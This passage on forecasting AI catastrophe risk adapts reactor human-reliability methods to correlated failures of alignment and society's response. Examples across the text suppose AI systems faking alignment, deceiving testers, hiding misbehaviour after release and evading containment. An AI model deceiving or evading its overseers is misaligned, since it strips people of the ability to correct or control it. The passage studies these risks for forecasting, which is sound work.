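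Analysts choose a level of dependence by considering whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether new information arrives between them. According to the NRC's handbook for analysing reactor events, revised in December 2025, the main cause of dependence is a misunderstanding of the situation that lasts from one action to the next. Misleading instruments can prolong the misunderstanding, while a new crew or a fresh alarm can correct it. Two errors are not dependent merely because they occur in the same accident.

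Applying these levels to AI is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the dependence between a developer's failure to align a system and a society's failure to contain it. Suppose alignment fails with probability 0.3, and N for society's response is 0.2. The joint probability is 6% at zero dependence, 7.2% at low, 9.4% at moderate, 18% at high and 30% at complete dependence. High dependence might be suitable if the company that missed the fault also runs the response, straight away and with no new evidence. Low or moderate dependence might suit a separate regulator that acts later on visible damage. (In the V example, certain failure would have a weight of 30%, which is between moderate and high.)

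The weights have little support even for reactors. Yang and Park (2026) explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated new weights from student operators on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the weight on certain failure ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Because all eight pairs had at least one such trial, the results can't be used to estimate how often errors are independent.

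The formulas also allow dependence in only one direction, because the chance of the second failure never falls below N. But a frightening AI disaster could make governments more likely to act. A forecaster who expects this needs a conditional estimate below N, which none of the five levels provides.

### Name the shared factor and average the products

Dependence is easier to judge when the forecaster can say where it comes from. Under this rule, the forecaster names the shared factor, divides the possibilities into its different states, estimates the probability of each premise in each state, and multiplies the two estimates within each state before averaging across states.

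The shared factor could be the strength of an institution that works on both prevention and recovery, since Sienicki and Sienicki note that preparations for recovery begin before anything fails. Suppose one government institute tests AI models before release and leads the response to emergencies. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it is strong.

| | Strong institute (60%) | Weak institute (40%) | Average |
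|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Nobody corrects the failure, given that it has happened | 30% | 70% | 46% |
| Both | 6% | 35% | 17.6% |

The joint probability is 17.6%. Multiplying the two averages gives 14.7%, which is too low. If alignment fails, the chance that the institute is strong falls from 60% to 37.5%, and a forecaster might average the products using these new weights, which gives 24%. That is too high because the products already include the chance that alignment fails, so the failure is counted twice. The original 60% and 40% are the right weights for the products. The new weights are right only for averaging the 30% and 70%, which gives 55%, the probability that nobody corrects the failure given that it happens.

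Dung and Mai offer a way to search for shared factors. They compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into present training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions:

- extreme or sudden growth in capability;
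- systems that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- narrow training that unexpectedly produces broad misbehaviour;
- tasks whose results are about as hard to judge as the tasks are to perform;
- good behaviour in training that doesn't carry over to new situations.

A forecaster who counted these as three separate safeguards would therefore be too optimistic. A better combination might be debate and representation engineering. In debate, AI systems expose each other's errors to a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate may uncover pretended alignment that representation engineering could miss, while representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge results. According to Dung and Mai's analysis, the only clear weakness the two methods share is that good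 behaviour in training may not continue outside it. Whether the methods can work together in practice is still unknown.

Dung and Mai's comparison leaves out monitoring and governance, so it covers mainly the alignment premise. A forecaster could extend it by asking which of the same conditions would also defeat society's response. Sudden jumps in capability and pretended alignment would both weaken that response. If results are hard to judge, a regulator that relies on inspecting a model's work would be less effective, but the power to shut down data centres would be less affected. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and identify weaknesses without giving probabilities, so the forecaster still has to estimate how likely each condition is and how much damage it would do.

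Naming one factor also doesn't remove the dependence caused by others. In the example, alignment failure despite a strong institute might mean that the system is unusually good at deception, and the next estimate should then be higher than 30%. The forecaster could add deception as another factor, but the number of estimates grows quickly. Three factors with two states each make eight possible worlds and require sixteen estimates.

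### Network models of AI risk

A Bayesian network can reduce that work. It is a diagram with a node for each event or condition and arrows from causes to effects. For each node, the modeller supplies only its probabilities given each combination of states of its direct causes. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the joint probability.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about using such networks for AI risk, illustrates them with a garden where rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the grass is wet. A network for the two premises can have the same shape. The strength of the institute affects whether alignment fails, and both the institute's strength and the failure affect whether anyone corrects the failure. The arrow from the institute to correction represents the shared factor, while the arrow from alignment failure to correction represents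 direct damage, such as the loss of trustworthy AI overseers in Grossi's argument. Treating warning shots as a separate variable, as Nanda suggests, would add another node.

Published models contain parts of this structure. The chapter describes MTAIR, which built Carlsmith's argument into a larger model alongside estimates based on more general considerations. The chapter also reproduces a sketch by Gruetzemacher (2022) in which cooperation between China and the US helps people solve alignment, which in turn affects whether AI causes human extinction. Cooperation would probably also help governments contain a misaligned system, and a modeller would need a separate arrow to include that benefit. Omitting an arrow assumes that one thing has no direct influence on another, so a network can contain the same mistake as a simple multiplication, although readers can see the assumption in the network.

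Forecasters have begun to supply conditional numbers that such networks could use. According to the chapter, McCaslin and colleagues (2024) asked experts how particular events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. The starting estimate of 17% would rise to 23.4% if there were a warning shot involving power-seeking by 2050, and fall to 10.5% if there were none. These experts evidently saw a warning shot as bad news overall, but we can't tell from a single total how much better chances of correction offset worse news about alignment. Forecasters on a forecasting platform addressed correction more directly, giving a 75% probability that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

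### Record each piece of evidence once

A forecaster can avoid counting evidence twice by keeping a table. Each row lists a piece of evidence, the shared factor it bears on, and how much more likely the evidence would be in one state of the factor than in the other. The forecaster updates the probability of the factor once for each row, then recalculates the probability of each premise, without using the evidence again as a separate reason for either one.

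Suppose outside auditors report that the institute has good staff and meets its deadlines, and that such a report is twice as likely if the institute is strong as if it is weak. The chance that the institute is strong then rises from 60% to 75%. This change alone lowers the probability of alignment failure from 32% to 27.5% and the joint probability from 17.6% to 13.3%. Counting the audit again at the correction premise would wrongly lower the joint probability to 11.5%.

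The NRC has a similar rule for individual human errors. If poor written procedures also make a task more complicated, analysts should adjust only for the procedures, because adjusting for complexity too would count one cause twice. But when poor training affects several actions, analysts adjust the estimate for each. A weak institute can likewise rightly raise the probability of both premises, as long as it affects each only once.

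Some evidence needs more than one line in the ledger. If a company has repeatedly fixed faults after they caused trouble, its record is encouraging about its repairs but discouraging about its ability to foresee problems. A law that lets a government halt a training run already under way may help correction without being much evidence about the institute. The forecaster has to enter such effects separately and check that they are separate. The ratios are also guesses, and a neat ledger can make them look more precise than they are.

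### Minimum values for joint failure

Reactor analysts also have to allow for shared causes that nobody has identified. Multiplying several small error probabilities can produce a figure lower than the chance that some neglected event, such as an operator's heart attack, would make all the actions fail. Guidance used by the NRC therefore recommends a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of several human errors. Analysts may go lower if they have good reason to believe there is little or no dependence between the errors.

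*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that a minimum keeps potentially important accidents from disappearing from an analysis, but shows how it can also overstate risk. Suppose two different combinations of errors each have a calculated probability below a minimum of 1 in 100,000, and the analyst raises both to that minimum. The computer model treats them as separate events, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. If the same heart attack would cause both combinations, the correct total is 1 in 100,000. A minimum can also make an accident with four or five opportunities for recovery look as likely as one with two or three, which could lead a plant to train its operators for the wrong emergencies.

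A newer method avoids this problem by modelling the shared cause as its own event. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, ask analysts to explain how one cause could defeat a group of actions. The analysts then enter that cause in the model once, where it can defeat any or all of the actions. A separate event covers causes that nobody has analysed. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws but wanted more documentation of the basis for identifying the groups.

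The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A forecaster might list five routes to catastrophe and add one percentage point to each for unknown shared causes, which adds five points to the total. If one unknown cause could open all five routes, the forecaster should add only one point. The reactor figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't apply to AI, but an allowance for unknown causes still makes sense if the forecaster includes it only once.

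### Check the answer by another route

A forecaster should write down a direct estimate of the whole risk before multiplying the conditional probabilities, since the product will influence any later estimate. If the direct estimate is 30% and the product is 17.6%, averaging them would hide the reason for the difference, such as a missing route to catastrophe or a conditional probability that is too low. Repeating the estimate with fewer premises can help find the problem, preferably with someone who hasn't seen the longer version. Carlsmith's shorter argument was a weak check because he already knew the result of the longer one.

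A forecaster can also test the estimates by reversing their order. In the institute example, the forecaster would start with the 46% chance that society couldn't contain a power-seeking system if one appeared, then estimate the chance that alignment fails in a world with such a society. The institute is probably weak in that world, so this chance is about 38%, compared with 32% in general. The product is again 17.6%.

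This test can mislead, because someone who ignores the dependence in both directions will multiply 32% by 46% and then 46% by 32%, and get 14.7% each time, which proves nothing. A better check is whether the second number changed, and whether the forecaster can say why. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some of their steps might be easier to estimate in a different order. For example, one could ask how fast chip production would grow if nothing derailed progress, instead of how likely a derailment is if production grows.

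Sometimes the exact dependence between the premises doesn't matter. Kichline and colleagues suggest setting the probability of the second failure to 1 and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In the institute example, this raises the joint probability to 32%. If a government would require the same safeguards at 14.7% and at 32%, it can make that decision without settling how strong the dependence is. This check doesn't improve the estimate itself.

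### Steps that nearly coincide

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a rule for steps that are nearly coterminous, meaning that if one comes true, the others almost certainly do too. The forecaster keeps the probability of the least likely step and sets the others to 100%. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of deceiving its testers and a 40% chance of hiding misbehaviour after release. If nearly every system that could do the first would also do the second, the chance of both is close to 30%, but multiplying the two probabilities would give 12%.

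The rule is exact only if the least likely step guarantees the others. It gives the highest joint probability the separate estimates allow, so it overstates the risk when the steps overlap only partly. In the institute example, it gives 32% instead of 17.6%, because society sometimes corrects alignment failures.

The rule of keeping only the lowest probability also fails if the numbers are already conditional. Carlsmith's probabilities for difficulty, damage and disempowerment are 40%, 65% and 40%, and each assumes that the earlier premises are true. Keeping only the lowest would raise the estimate of their joint probability from 10.4% to 40%. But the last 40% is the probability of disempowerment once the damage has already happened, so it can't be used as the probability of all three premises together.

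Thornsbury and colleagues allow a similar shortcut for reactors. An analyst may use the lowest probability in a group of errors as the probability of their shared cause, but only if that error could arise from the same cause as the others and the analysts studied all of them in similar detail. As a first approximation, the probabilities should also be within a factor of ten of each other. Otherwise, the analyst must estimate the probability of the shared cause separately. An AI forecaster could apply the same test by describing one event that would make all the steps come true. Successful deception might let an AI pass tests and avoid early incidents, but it would not guarantee that governments fail to respond, because they might still act on visible damage.

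### Objections to the rules

The chain rule is valid, as some people point out when they blame the errors only on careless conditioning, and all four rules are ways of finding the numbers it requires. But people can enter a bad number into a valid formula without noticing. Reactor analysts also know the chain rule, and they still use worksheets, dependence levels and minimum values because competent people can overlook a common cause or adjust too little for it.

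The opposite objection is that nobody can imagine a world with failed alignment well enough to estimate anything in it. This is partly true, and it is a good reason to give a range. In the earlier illustration with alignment failure at 30%, the joint probability rises from 7.2% under low dependence to 18% under high dependence. A forecaster with no good reason to choose between those levels would be more honest to report the whole range than a single figure. A direct estimate of catastrophe has the same difficulty, because it also depends on what the forecaster thinks would happen after alignment failed.

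A forecaster can also rule out some reasons for hope without imagining every detail of a world where alignment has failed. For example, if a misaligned system has passed every test, those tests give no reason to expect that people will catch it later.

The limits of imagination matter most for very low estimates. Suppose careful conditioning gives a joint probability of 0.1%, but the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that this whole picture of AI failure is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 20%. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the picture is wrong.
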